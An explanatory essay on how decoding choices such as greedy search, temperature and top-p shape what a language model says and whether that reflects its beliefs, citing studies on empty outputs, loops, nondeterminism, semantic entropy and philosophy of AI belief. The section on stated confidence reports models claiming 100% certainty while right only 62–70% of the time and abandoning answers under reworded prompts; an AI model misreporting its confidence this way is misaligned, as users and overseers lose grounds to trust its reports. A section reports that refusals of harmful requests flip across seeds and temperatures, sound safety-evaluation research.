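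Yoshida and colleagues also describe noise that does the opposite. If a writer misspells one word in ten at random, sampled 100-word stories have ten errors on average, and only about one in 38,000 has none. The most probable story has no errors, because the correct spelling of each word is the most probable one. So taking the top score removes some kinds of accident, as the defender says.

They then ran exact search on 1,000 instructions with three models the size of chatbots at the time. The most probable output was empty for 70.7% of instructions with LLaMA-7B, which had learned only to predict text, 16% with Alpaca, and 7.7% with Guanaco. Alpaca and Guanaco are versions of LLaMA-7B with further training on complete replies, and their lower figures suggest that this training makes the problem rarer. All three models are small and old by present standards.

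Fixing the length in advance also helped. In a translation model and a small story model, the most probable output of a given length was nearly always fluent, provided it was long enough, though the search took so much computation that these tests were limited to 12 tokens. But someone has to choose the length, and the choice changes what counts as the model's answer.

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argued that the single most probable translation is the wrong thing to look at. They trained models to translate between English and three other languages (German, Nepali and Sinhala) and drew 1,000 samples for each sentence. On text like the training data, the distinct translations in these samples together accounted for 16% to 58% of the total probability on average, depending on the language pair. For Nepali and Sinhala on less familiar text, the figure was below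 1%. When so many translations share the probability, the top one may be only slightly ahead of thousands of others, and Eikema and Aziz call it "essentially arbitrary". For some sentences, the samples included an empty translation, but typically only once in 1,000 draws.

They recommend choosing a translation that resembles the others. The program draws 30 samples, compares each with the rest using a measure of similarity, and returns the one with the highest average. An empty translation resembles nothing else, so it loses. This method, called minimum Bayes risk decoding, scored 28.8 on the less familiar text, against 28.6 for beam search and 22.4 for a single sample. (The score here is METEOR, another measure of similarity to a human translation.)

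The low score for single samples shows that a random draw is a poor guide to the model's best answer, even though the whole set of draws describes the model well. The two search methods also rest on different ideas of success. Aboulalaâ explains that choosing the most probable text is the right rule only if an exact match counts as success and everything else counts equally as failure, so that a translation with one misplaced comma is as bad as a blank one.

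### Repetition and loops

Greedy decoding avoided empty translations, but it often produces repetition in longer texts. In 2019, Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 continue the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens. They counted a text as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. With greedy decoding, 73.66% of the texts were repetitive, compared with 0.28% of texts written by people and 0.22% of texts sampled at T = 1 without a cut-off.

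Each time a phrase was repeated, GPT-2 assigned a higher probability to repeating it again. Holtzman and colleagues also found that human writing regularly includes words that the model considers improbable. They suggest that people avoid stating the obvious, so text that always uses the most predictable word would be inherently unnatural. If so, better training wouldn't make greedy text resemble a person's carefully chosen words.

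Later models improved, but the problem returned with reasoning models. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open-weight reasoning models the mathematics problems from two years of AIME. They counted a reply as looping if any sequence of 30 items of text appeared at least 20 times. Every model looped at low temperatures, including in 76% of replies from a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 37% from one with 32 billion in the same family. Developers of reasoning models commonly advise against low temperatures for this reason.

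One task required the model to pair up letters into two-letter words. Under greedy decoding, it counted the pairings correctly, then kept restating that each word is a sorted pair. It never reached an answer, so it would be strange to call this reply the model's considered answer.

Pipis and colleagues offer an explanation that resembles the problem with paraphrases. Suppose a model's training examples take a useful step 70% of the time and go back to the start 30% of the time. If the model can't tell which of five possible steps is the useful one, it gives each of them 14%. The five steps still total 70%, but going back is the most likely single option, so greedy decoding goes back every time. They produced loops of this kind in small models trained to find a path through a network with five branches.

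The loops are evidence about the weights. OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model trained on the output of the larger QwQ-32B, looped in 30% of its greedy replies, while QwQ-32B looped in only 4%. If the small model had learned perfectly, the rates would have been about the same. Raising the temperature stops most loops but doesn't supply what the small model failed to learn, and its replies remained longer than the larger model's. A defender of greedy decoding can fairly say that it exposed a weakness that sampling hid. That is useful for diagnosis, but it doesn't give the user the model's opinion.

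Greedy decoding can also lower accuracy. In the AutoDeco tests, DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved fewer mathematics problems with greedy decoding than with sampling at T = 1. Low temperatures helped the models that Karan and Du tested, so the effect varies. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Test-Time Computing* (2025) analyses a simplified task in which a model has to work out the hidden coefficients of a formula from a few examples, improving its guess step by step. Greedy decoding often cycles between the same wrong guesses. With ten coefficients, it provably succeeds at most about 20% of the time, while a majority vote over sampled attempts succeeds at least 99.8% of the time after enough steps.

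### Do identical questions get identical replies?

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, but its output can still vary. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), the output stays the same only if the weights, prompt, settings and numerical environment all do. Operators of a busy service rarely control the numerical environment.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, measured how much greedy output varies between runs. The researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature 0 and generated 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different replies, and the most common appeared 78 times.

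All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to where they named Feynman's birthplace. At the next token, 992 replies continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of the city, so this difference hardly changed the answer, but the replies can differ more after that.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is too small to register, but subtracting 10^20 from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes users' requests in groups whose size depends on how busy it is, and the group's size changes the order of additions. Other people's requests can therefore change the wording of a reply, although their text never enters the calculation for it.

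Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the size of the group. All 1,000 replies were then identical. The change slowed generation. In a separate test with a smaller model, producing 1,000 short replies took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after some improvements. Engineers can therefore fix the variation, and it is no reason to think that greedy decoding is actually random.

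When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change in their probabilities can change the greedy output. Suppose one token has a probability of 50.1% and another has 49.9%, and rounding reverses the two figures. A sampler at T = 1 would hardly behave differently, since each token would still come up about half the time. Greedy decoding would switch from always choosing the first to always choosing the second.

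*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that such near-ties are common in reasoning models. The researchers ran greedy decoding on 12 combinations of hardware and system settings. With a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the 2024 AIME varied with a standard deviation of up to 9 percentage points, or nearly 3 of the 30 questions. With 32-bit numbers, the variation almost disappeared. If the greedy reply were the model's considered answer, its considered answer to a mathematics problem could depend on which graphics card it ran on.

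Perfect repeatability wouldn't establish much either, because a reply can be repeatable for reasons unrelated to its merits. A sampler that starts from the same seed on the same equipment also repeats itself, and it would repeat "frozen" as reliably as "cold". *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) goes further and argues against making models deterministic at all, on the grounds that the variation between replies is part of how they work, but the point about repeatability doesn't depend on that argument.

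### What makes an answer considered

In philosophy, a considered answer is usually one that a person reaches by weighing reasons and would stand by on reflection. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls set aside moral judgements that people make hesitantly or when they are upset or frightened, and called the remaining ones considered judgements. People can still revise these after comparing them with their principles.

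The top token need not meet this standard. A person asked for the first word that comes to mind after "doctor" may say "nurse" every time without weighing anything. That answer ranks first and is repeatable, but the person may reject it a moment later as a description of who works with doctors.

A model may weigh reasons as it calculates each set of scores, but it finishes that calculation before the decoder acts, and it sends the same scores to a greedy decoder as to a sampler. Greedy decoding then picks the highest-scoring token without any further weighing, and discards the information about how close the alternatives were.

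The defender's better argument is that sampling can discard the answer the model favored after weighing the options. If a model calculates at length and gives the right answer 80% probability, sampling at T = 1 still produces something else one time in five. This is a reason not to treat a single sample as the considered answer, but it supports the greedy answer only if the top token belongs to the best-supported answer. The example of "No" against three forms of "yes" shows that it may not.

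A reasoning trace, the working that some models write before an answer, comes closer to consideration than greedy output does. The model can state a reason, test it and change course, and its final answer depends on the text it has written so far. In *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness*, Candussio (2026) built a simple version in which the model proposes an answer, comments on whether it is correct, and then chooses a final answer in light of both. On questions that require combining several sources, this did considerably better than the model's immediate answers, which Candussio calls "spontaneous". Philosophers draw the same contrast between spontaneous and considered answers, and here it depends on what the model writes before it answers, whichever decoder it uses.

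A reasoning trace doesn't prove that the model considered its answer, because the written reasons may differ from the calculations that produced the answer, just as people sometimes invent reasons afterwards. The decoder also selects every word of the trace, and greedy decoding can get the trace stuck in a loop. When that happens, sampling lets the model finish its reasoning.

The other half of the idea is standing by an answer, which agreement across samples captures. If a model reasons afresh 20 times and reaches the same conclusion 19 times, that conclusion doesn't depend much on chance variation in any one trace. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that a vote over independent samples settles on the most frequent answer as the number of samples grows. With three possible answers and a lead of 20 percentage points, 200 samples give the leading answer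 at least a 96% chance of winning the vote. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found that combining several sampled runs also gave a closer match between models' reasoning effort and people's.

Voting on meanings requires first deciding which answers count as the same. *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (2026) describes a procedure that merges identical texts, groups answers that a grader would treat as equivalent, and returns the answer of the largest group. Computer programs count as equivalent if they behave identically on a set of test inputs. This grouping avoids the problem with paraphrases, but greedy decoding can't use it because it never compares complete answers.

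The winner of a vote still depends on the temperature. In the frozen lake example, yes would win at T = 1 or 0.5, and no would win at 0.25. An answer can also be stable without good reasons behind it, because a model that learned a false date will repeat it in every sample. And because each sample is generated without access to the others, a vote doesn't test their arguments against each other as a discussion would.

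A model's closest equivalent to a considered answer is probably one it reaches in separate reasoning traces and keeps when someone presents a good objection. Testing for this doesn't require greedy decoding, and a greedy answer could fail the test.

### Short factual answers

The defender's best reply is that these distinctions often make no difference. When a question has one short answer, the greedy output, the most probable sentence, the most probable meaning and the winner of a vote tend to be the same.

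If a complete reply has a probability above 50%, greedy decoding is guaranteed to produce it. The reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so each token must also have a probability above 50%, and greedy decoding picks every one of them. No other reply or meaning can be more probable, because less than half of the probability remains for all other replies together. A vote over enough samples at T = 1 gives the same result.

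Yoshida and colleagues found some evidence that this matters in practice. When LLaMA-7B's most probable output wasn't empty, the instruction was usually a factual request with a single answer. For the two models trained on complete replies, instructions that led to an empty output were generally much more open-ended.

*Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) argues for greedy decoding when a model answers questions about pictures. Most of the answers in its tests were numbers, single words or a choice among the letters A to D, and a few tokens usually held most of the probability. The researchers prove that greedy decoding is the best method when the probability distribution meets a certain condition, and they report accuracy results consistent with the proof. They also examined 177 questions that greedy decoding got right and sampling got wrong. Most involved numbers,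 and in more than half of those the sampled number was off by over 20%. Because this set excludes questions where sampling did better, it illustrates how sampling fails but doesn't measure how often.

When a model reads a chart with a bar at 40, someone who defends greedy output as the model's considered answer can reasonably treat the greedy "40" as that answer and a sampled "52" as a slip. The argument doesn't extend to long replies, because any particular long reply is extremely improbable. Even if every token has a probability of 90%, a particular 500-token reply has a probability of about 1 in 10^23. The core claim of a long reply may still stay the same across samples, but finding it requires comparing many replies.

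When one reply has a probability above 50%, greedy decoding has little advantage over sampling. That reply is also the most common result of sampling at T = 1, and a lower temperature makes it even more common.

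## Whether changing the sampler changes what is said or believed

Changing the temperature changes how often each reply appears. It doesn't always change what the AI says, because differently worded replies can mean the same thing. Whether it changes what the AI believes depends on what a belief is, and philosophers disagree about that.

### Words, claims and commitments

A statement consists of particular words, makes a claim and carries a commitment. The claim, which philosophers call a proposition, is what has to be the case for the statement to be true. The commitment is what speakers take on by making the claim, such as having to defend it when someone objects or withdraw it when it proves false. The table compares three replies with "The lake is frozen."

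| Reply | Words | Claim about the lake | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The lake has frozen over." | Different | Same | Same |
| "I think the lake is frozen." | Different | Same | Weaker |
| "The lake is deep." | Different | Different | Same |

The sampler picks tokens, so it can affect the claim and the commitment only by changing the words. The changed words can come much earlier than the sentence they affect. If the sampler happens to open a reply with "Once upon a time", the later sentence "The lake is frozen" is part of a story and doesn't commit anyone to a claim about a real lake.

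Some philosophers doubt that chatbots can take on commitments at all. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that users engage in a kind of make-believe, treating the chatbot as a character who can assert things. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) discusses a similar idea, "quasi-testimony", for machine output that feels like an assertion to the user and should be true. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) rejects the make-believe account as a compromise between those who think chatbots make assertions and those who don't. The difference between words and claims matters on all these accounts. Even a user who only pretends that the chatbot asserted something pretends something different when the reply says "cold" instead of "frozen".

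### One reply at two temperatures

For a single reply, we can ask whether the AI would have said the same thing at another temperature. The answer depends on the random number that the software drew. In the lake example, the numbers from 0 to 1 correspond to these words:

| Random number | Word at T = 1 | Word at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.51 | cold | cold |
| 0.51 to 0.67 | cold | deep |
| 0.67 to 0.81 | deep | deep |
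| 0.81 to 0.91 | deep | frozen |
| 0.91 to 1 | frozen | frozen |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changes the word for about a quarter of the random numbers. In about half the cases where the system calls the lake frozen at temperature 2, it would also have done so at temperature 1 with the same random number.

These figures depend on the order in which the software lists the tokens. With another order, different replies would change, but at least 16% would change in any order, because "cold" loses that much probability. The comparison also covers only one token. Once two replies differ by a word, the model continues from different texts, and the same random numbers no longer lead to comparable choices.

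### Grouping replies by meaning

To find out whether a sampler changes claims or only words, we can draw many replies and group those that mean the same. In *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar turned this idea into a measurement. Their method puts two replies in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. It then adds up the probability in each group and calculates the entropy of the groups, which they call semantic entropy:

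semantic entropy = −Σ P(meaning) × ln P(meaning)

It is zero if every reply means the same thing, and it grows as the replies divide more evenly among more meanings.

Suppose a user asks ten times whether it is safe to walk on the lake. Four replies say "No, the ice is too thin", three say "Stay off, because the ice is too thin", two say "The ice is too thin, so no", and one says "Yes, the ice will hold you." The four wordings have shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, but the first three mean the same thing, so 90% of the replies say no and 10% say yes. If the user had asked how deep the lake was and received four different depths in the same proportions, each wording would make a different claim.

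| | Entropy of wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Three warnings and one assurance | 1.28 | 0.33 |
| Four different depths | 1.28 | 1.28 |

Grouping answers by meaning separates paraphrase from disagreement, but temperature still affects the result. In an earlier example, a model asked whether the lake is frozen gave "No" a probability of 35%, while "Yes", "Certainly" and "Indeed" shared the other 65%. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the entropy of the words from 1.36 to 1.27, because "No", the most probable word, becomes more common. The semantic entropy rises slightly, from 0.65 to 0.69, because the probabilities of yes and no are now closer to equal. An operator who lowers the temperature to get more consistent answers can therefore get more predictable wording but answers that disagree more often about whether the lake is frozen.

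The grouping also depends on how strict the rule is. When Thinking Machines repeatedly asked a model about Richard Feynman, some replies gave his birthplace as Queens and others as New York City. Being born in Queens implies being born in New York City, but not the reverse, so the two-way rule counts two claims even though a person could consistently believe both.

### How often decisions change

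Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often models refuse a request in some runs but not in others. He sent 876 requests from two standard collections of harmful prompts to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model responded to each request at four temperatures, with five random seeds per temperature, giving 70,080 replies. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

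Across all 20 combinations of temperature and seed, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model. The next table shows the percentage of requests for which changing the seed at a fixed temperature changed the label.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 17.6 | 15.4 |
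| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.1 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 |

The average rises from 7.8% at T = 0 to 19.4% at T = 1. Most decisions are therefore stable even with ordinary sampling, and the unstable ones cluster in certain subjects. Requests involving copyright were by far the least stable, while the 15 requests about self-harm were the most stable. Larsen suggests that decisions are less stable when it is unclear whether a request is harmful.

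His results also show that the wording can change while the decision stays the same. At T = 0, where small numerical differences can still alter the output, Qwen 2.5's wording varied across five seeds for 82.4% of requests, but the label varied for only 9.2%. These labels are coarser than claims, since two refusals can give quite different reasons.

Many of the changes were between refusing and giving a hedged, partial answer. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average share of requests whose label changed fell by more than half, from 24.9% to 11.4%. Counting them as compliance instead reduced it to 17.8%.

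Some of the instability comes from the judge. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to each of 154 requests at T = 0, but for nine of those requests the judge gave the identical replies different labels. The judge was running at a temperature of 1, which probably contributed. So if people use a second AI to read an AI's replies, the second AI's sampler can also affect what they think the first one said.

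All four models are small, and larger ones may change less between settings. But the results are a reason not to assume that safety behaviour tested at one setting will hold at another. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) likewise reports that as the temperature rises, models using ordinary sampling lose more of the refusals they give under greedy decoding.

### A claim asserted 70% of the time

A change in what an AI says need not reflect a change in what it believes. Suppose a user asks whether the lake is frozen, and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 70% and "No" 30% at T = 1. Changing the temperature raises both probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales them:

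| | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 60% | 70% | 84% | 100% |
| "No" | 40% | 30% | 16% | 0% |

The model computes the same two logits in every column. If an AI's confidence were how often it asserts a claim, an operator could raise its confidence from 60% to 100% without giving it any evidence about the lake.

How often a person gives an answer doesn't track how confident they are in it either. Someone who is 70% sure that a lake is frozen, and has to answer yes or no, will normally say yes. If asked ten times, they won't say no three times to represent their doubt. Greedy decoding likewise always gives the favoured answer, however narrow its lead. An AI that always says yes at T = 0 could therefore still be only 70% confident, if it has any confidence at all.

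### Three kinds of evidence about confidence

Researchers who test language models often attribute credences, or degrees of belief, to them. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, examine the evidence for these claims, using the question of whether David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club*. They distinguish three sources:

- reported confidence, as when a model asked how sure it is answers "75%";
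- consistency across samples, as when a model names Fincher in 95 of 100 separate replies;
- output probabilities, as when a model asked "True or False?" gives "True" a probability of 75%.

They argue that the decoder can distort all three. If a model has credences, these presumably lie in its weights, whereas someone else chooses the temperature. A reported confidence is itself sampled, so chance determines which of several possible reports appears. The consistency of the answers varies with temperature, as it does for the frozen lake, and so do the output probabilities.

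Top-p causes the same problem. When p is close to 0, nearly any model will answer the same way every time, and a researcher could mistake the effect of the setting for conviction in the model.

Keeling and Street suggest that researchers could avoid the distortion by sampling at the temperature used in training, typically 1, and setting top-p to 1, which excludes no tokens. The frequencies of the answers would then reflect what the model learned. This works best for a model trained only to predict text, since reinforcement learning weakens the case for treating any temperature as the model's own.

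At a neutral setting, the frequencies of a model's answers would accurately reflect its probabilities for words, but Keeling and Street say that we lack an account of why those frequencies should reveal its credences. A model could say "Yes" 70% of the time because it is 70% confident, or because 70% of the writers it learned from would have said yes.

The copy with a doubled last layer would say "Yes" 84% of the time at T = 1, although every calculation before the last layer is the same as in the original. It would be odd to say that the copy is more confident about the lake. To avoid that conclusion, a researcher would have to sample the copy at T = 2. The current weights don't show that this is necessary, so the researcher would need to know that an engineer changed them after training.

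### Distortion and loss

Researchers can sometimes undo the effect of a setting they know about. For example, if "Yes" has a probability of 60.4% at T = 2, squaring the two probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 100% recovers the original 70%, so changing the temperature lost no information.

Other settings do lose information. A top-p of 0.6 keeps only "Yes", because its 70% probability exceeds the threshold on its own. The system then answers "Yes" every time, so nobody can tell from its answers whether "No" had a probability of 30% or 3%. Greedy decoding loses the same information.

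Correcting for temperature is harder in practice. A researcher who has only the replies must estimate the probabilities from them, and with 100 replies the estimate can easily be off by nine percentage points, which is nearly as large as the difference between T = 1 and T = 2 in this example. The correction also assumes one-word answers. In longer replies, temperature acts at every token, and the frequency of a claim depends on all the wordings that could express it.

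Evidence can therefore still be useful when an outside factor affects it. The case against reading confidence from the decoder's output is strongest when the answer is long, the settings are unknown, or a cut-off is applied.

### From words to beliefs

A researcher who knows the exact probabilities of a model's words still has to convert them into a credence about the world. Keeling and Street consider several rules for doing this and reject them all. To see how the rules differ, suppose a model asked whether the lake is frozen gives "Yes" 45%, "Absolutely" 15%, "No" 20% and "Probably" 12%, and spreads the remaining 8% over thousands of other tokens.

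| Rule for the credence | T = 1 | T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes" | 45% | 72% |
| "Yes" and words that mean the same | 60% | 81% |
| The same, as a share of all clear yes and no answers | 75% | 85% |

Measuring a model's credence by the probability of "Yes" alone leaves out "Absolutely". Adding the probabilities of the two words still gives too low a credence, because some probability goes to words such as "triangle" that don't answer the question. Dividing by the total probability of yes and no answers fixes this, but it leaves out "Probably", which is a real answer that expresses some doubt. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine the probability of a word like "Probably" with the confidence the word expresses.

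Question wording and the choice of rule, as well as temperature, make it hard to measure what a model believes. A model can give different probabilities for "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?", even though they mean the same thing. At T = 1, the choice of rule changes the credence in this example by 30 percentage points, more than most changes of temperature would.

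### Stated confidence

Asking a model for its confidence avoids these rules, but the scores it gives can be unreliable. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Pawitan and Holmes (2025) tested three models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and Mistral Large 2. After each answer, they asked the model for a confidence score from 0 to 100. On 250 questions about whether arguments were logically valid, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo gave 100 every time. Mistral gave 100 for 79% of its answers and 95 for the rest. The models' first answers on this task and a similar task about causes were right 62% to 70% of the time.

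Pawitan and Holmes set the temperature to 0 throughout to reduce randomness, so sampling can't explain the overconfidence. They also found that token probabilities only partly explained the stated scores.

Temperature can affect stated confidence only by changing which score the decoder picks, and the size of the effect depends on how much the likely scores differ. If a model gives the score "100" a probability of 80% and "95" the other 20%, the average score is 99 at T = 1 and 98.3 at T = 2. If it instead gives "90" a probability of 55% and "50" the other 45%, the average is 72 at T = 1, while greedy decoding always produces 90.

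Stated confidence can therefore stay nearly the same while the answers become less consistent. A model of the first kind could output "Yes" 70% of the time at T = 1 and 60% at T = 2, and express almost complete certainty in both cases.

How often a model keeps its answers when asked to reconsider is another sign of its confidence. Pawitan and Holmes asked the models to reconsider 187 answers about causes. When they told Mistral to think again carefully, it kept only 13% of its answers. When they first asked for a confidence score and then explained that they always ask for a second check, it kept 98%. GPT-4o kept 83% with the first prompt and 98% with the second. These models are old now, but a sign that can move from 13% to 98% when the prompt is reworded is no more stable than one that depends on temperature.

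### Belief inside the network

If beliefs are internal states of the network, changing the temperature should not change them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contrasts this representationalist view with dispositionalist views, which define belief by how it shows in behaviour.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes beliefs that are currently active from those that are merely available. A person has the standing belief that Paris is the capital of France even when asleep. He places a neural network's standing beliefs in its weights and its active judgements in its activations, the numbers it calculates as it processes a text. The decoder acts after these calculations, so two systems with the same weights and the same text so far will have the same activations, even if one runs at T = 0.5 and the other at T =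 2.

Researchers have some ways to examine these states directly. Chalmers describes an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues studied a network that had learned to play the board game Othello. They trained a probe, a separate program that reads the network's activations, to tell which squares had black or white tiles. When they altered the activations so that a black tile on one square registered as white, the network made moves that suited a white tile. The state carried information about the board and guided play, which is much of what people expect of a belief.

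Probes have also used a language model's activations to predict, better than chance, whether a statement given to the model is true. Keeling and Street consider this suggestive but inconclusive, because the activations might represent something correlated with truth rather than truth itself, and even a representation of truth might not come with a degree of confidence. They claim only that language models plausibly have credences.

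Goldstein and Levinstein defend the idea that language models may have beliefs. They look for both internal representations and dispositions to act, and find the evidence about action suggestive but not decisive. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* also argues that researchers need behavioural evidence, as well as internal states, to attribute attitudes to a model.

If what a system believes depends partly on its behaviour, it may also depend on the sampler. According to Chalmers, on some theories an internal state represents whatever it carries information about, while on others what it represents depends on how the system uses it. If a decoder always picked the less probable of "Yes" and "No", a state that reliably occurs when the text describes a frozen lake would make the system deny that the lake is frozen. The state would still represent a frozen lake on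 a theory based on information, but this is less clear on a theory based on use, where the answer depends on whether the decoder is part of the system using the state. Chalmers notes that theories increasingly combine information and use, so locating belief inside the network doesn't completely rule out a role for the decoder.

### Belief as an interpretation of behaviour

Interpretivists hold that a system believes something if its behaviour makes the most sense on the assumption that it does, whatever its internal state. Many philosophers find this too generous, so Chalmers uses a weaker term in his work on what people talk to when they talk to language models. A system has a *quasi-belief* that the lake is frozen if someone could reasonably interpret its behaviour as that of a system that believes the lake is frozen. He leaves open whether a quasi-belief is a real belief.

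Quasi-beliefs are easy to have. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes a passage in which Chalmers calls them "cheap". Chalmers's example is a robot vacuum cleaner with a map, which counts as quasi-believing that the flat has a certain shape.

On this account, the sampler can help determine what a system quasi-believes, because it helps produce the behaviour that an observer interprets. At T = 0, the chatbot says that the lake is frozen whenever anyone asks, and an observer would naturally treat it as believing this. At T = 2, it says so 60% of the time and denies it otherwise. The observer might then describe it as undecided, as leaning towards yes, or as having no settled view.

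Someone who thinks the sampler doesn't affect what the AI believes can reply that good interpreters take circumstances into account. When a friend mumbles after a dental anaesthetic, listeners don't conclude that the friend's opinions have changed. Similarly, an interpreter who knows that T = 2 flattens the probabilities can allow for that and attribute the same quasi-belief at every temperature. Chalmers's definition leaves room for this because it refers to an "appropriate interpretation scheme". But the interpreter then needs a view about which behaviour is undistorted, which means looking again for a neutral setting.

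The reply also assumes that the sampler is one of the system's circumstances rather than part of the system being interpreted. Congdon finds it obvious that users talk to a combination of the weights, the conversation so far and the inference algorithm (the procedure that runs the model to produce text). If the decoder is part of that procedure, interpreting the system includes interpreting what the decoder does.

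Congdon's main objection to quasi-beliefs is that a single instruction can reverse them. A model told to play a villain will soon appear to hold the opposite values, and he thinks something so easily reversed is closer to a prediction about the context than to a state of mind. Changing the temperature has a milder effect. If there is only one word for yes and one for no, the less probable word won't become the more common one at any temperature above zero. Temperature can reverse the majority answer only when an answer has several wordings, as in the example with "Certainly" and "Indeed".

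### Inconsistency as evidence against belief

The instability of models' answers is also an argument against attributing beliefs of any kind to them. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) examines what it calls the robustness strategy, the argument that apparently humanlike behaviour breaks down too easily to support the claim that a model has a mind. A chatbot that says a lake is frozen, then denies it when the user regenerates the reply, seems like a good example.

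Inconsistency that comes from the sampler is weak evidence that a model lacks a belief. If the operator set the temperature to 0, the chatbot would give the same answer nearly every time, even though nothing the model calculates about the question would have changed. Failures that persist across settings, such as contradictory answers to two versions of one question, are better evidence.

Chalmers replies to the argument from unreliability that a stable right answer suggests the model has a true belief, and a stable wrong answer suggests it has a false one. If a model gives no stable answer, he suggests, it makes different judgements at different times. In his work on quasi-beliefs, he adds that a core of consistent behaviour is enough for interpretation, even if the model has no quasi-beliefs on some subjects.

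The idea that the model makes different judgements at different times fits a model that reasons before each answer, but it fits less well when the model answers in one word. When the user regenerates the reply to the question about the lake, the model repeats the calculation and gets the same probabilities, 70% and 30%. If active judgements lie in the activations, as Chalmers proposes, the model made the same judgement both times before the sampler picked a word, and only the answer differed.

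### What the model does with its own words

Each sampled token becomes input for the next step, so the sampler's choice affects the network's later activations. In an example from Keeling and Street, a model asked who directed *Fight Club* may produce "David", and its activations from then on differ from those it would have had after "Quentin". Someone who locates beliefs in the activations must therefore accept that the sampler can affect beliefs.

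Suppose the user asks whether the lake is frozen and then whether it is safe to cross. At T = 1, the model answers "Yes" to the first question in 70% of conversations and "No" in the other 30%. It then gives "safe" a probability of 60% after a "Yes" and 5% after a "No". A random number used to sample the first answer has therefore put the model in a different state in the two groups by the time of the second question.

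The temperature affects the model's activations only through the words that are sampled. A "Yes" drawn at T = 2 leads to the same activations as one drawn at T = 0.5 or one the user inserted into the transcript, because the model receives the same text. To someone who regards the decoder as outside equipment, the sampler therefore resembles a source of information that the model then uses.

This comparison leaves out that the transcript presents the word as the AI's own. According to Chalmers, the user talks to something that lasts through a conversation because each step inherits the history of earlier steps, roughly as memories. If so, a sampled "Yes" becomes a memory of having said yes. People also change their views to fit what they remember saying, though they usually had some reason for saying it.

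The user's reaction can strengthen the effect. In their later work on characters, Keeling and Street argue that the minds of chatbot characters emerge as the user and the model each try to predict the other. A user who reads "Yes" may ask which skates to bring, and the model now has two pieces of text that imply the lake is frozen. On their view, the sampler helps shape the character's beliefs from the first reply onwards, partly by influencing what the user says next.

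However, a model doesn't always repeat its earlier answers. When Pawitan and Holmes asked models to reconsider their answers to the questions on logical validity, GPT-4o changed 18% of its answers and the original GPT-4 changed 83%.

The effect of a sampled word normally ends with the conversation. In a new conversation, the model again assigns "Yes" a 70% probability because its weights are the same. In Chalmers's terms, sampling can change a model's active judgements but not its standing beliefs. But if a developer trains the model by scoring the reply and updating the weights, the sampled word can have a small lasting effect.

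The difference between these two kinds of belief is much larger in reasoning models. Suppose a model reasons for a thousand words about whether the lake is frozen. In seven of ten runs, its reasoning leads it to give "Yes" a probability of 99%, and in the other three it gives "Yes" only 2%. A researcher who reads the output probabilities at the end of any one run will find the model almost certain of one answer or the other. A researcher who compares the ten answers will find it about 70% confident in "Yes". Both measurements are correct, but the first is taken after one particular line of reasoning and the second across the lines of reasoning that the sampler could have produced.

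## Temperature as a creativity or personality control

Developers' guides, including Mistral's, often describe temperature as a setting that ranges from precise to creative. Together AI, a company that runs open-weight models for operators, suggests 0 for factual tasks, 0.7 for general chat and 0.9 to 1.2 for creative writing. If raising the temperature really made a model more creative, operators would be choosing part of its character, and the same weights could produce a careful character for one customer and an imaginative one for another.

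Together AI also writes that sampling settings "do not change the model itself" and have a small effect compared with the prompt. Most of the evidence fits these two remarks better than the idea that temperature controls creativity.

### What a higher temperature can add

Mistral illustrates temperature by asking one of its small models for the best mythical creature in a single word. With greedy decoding, the answer is always "Dragon". At T = 0.2, the decoder can also pick "Un", which is probably the start of "Unicorn". The beginnings of "Pegasus" and "Phoenix" are a little further down the list. The model had already scored all of these tokens, and changing the temperature doesn't add new ones.

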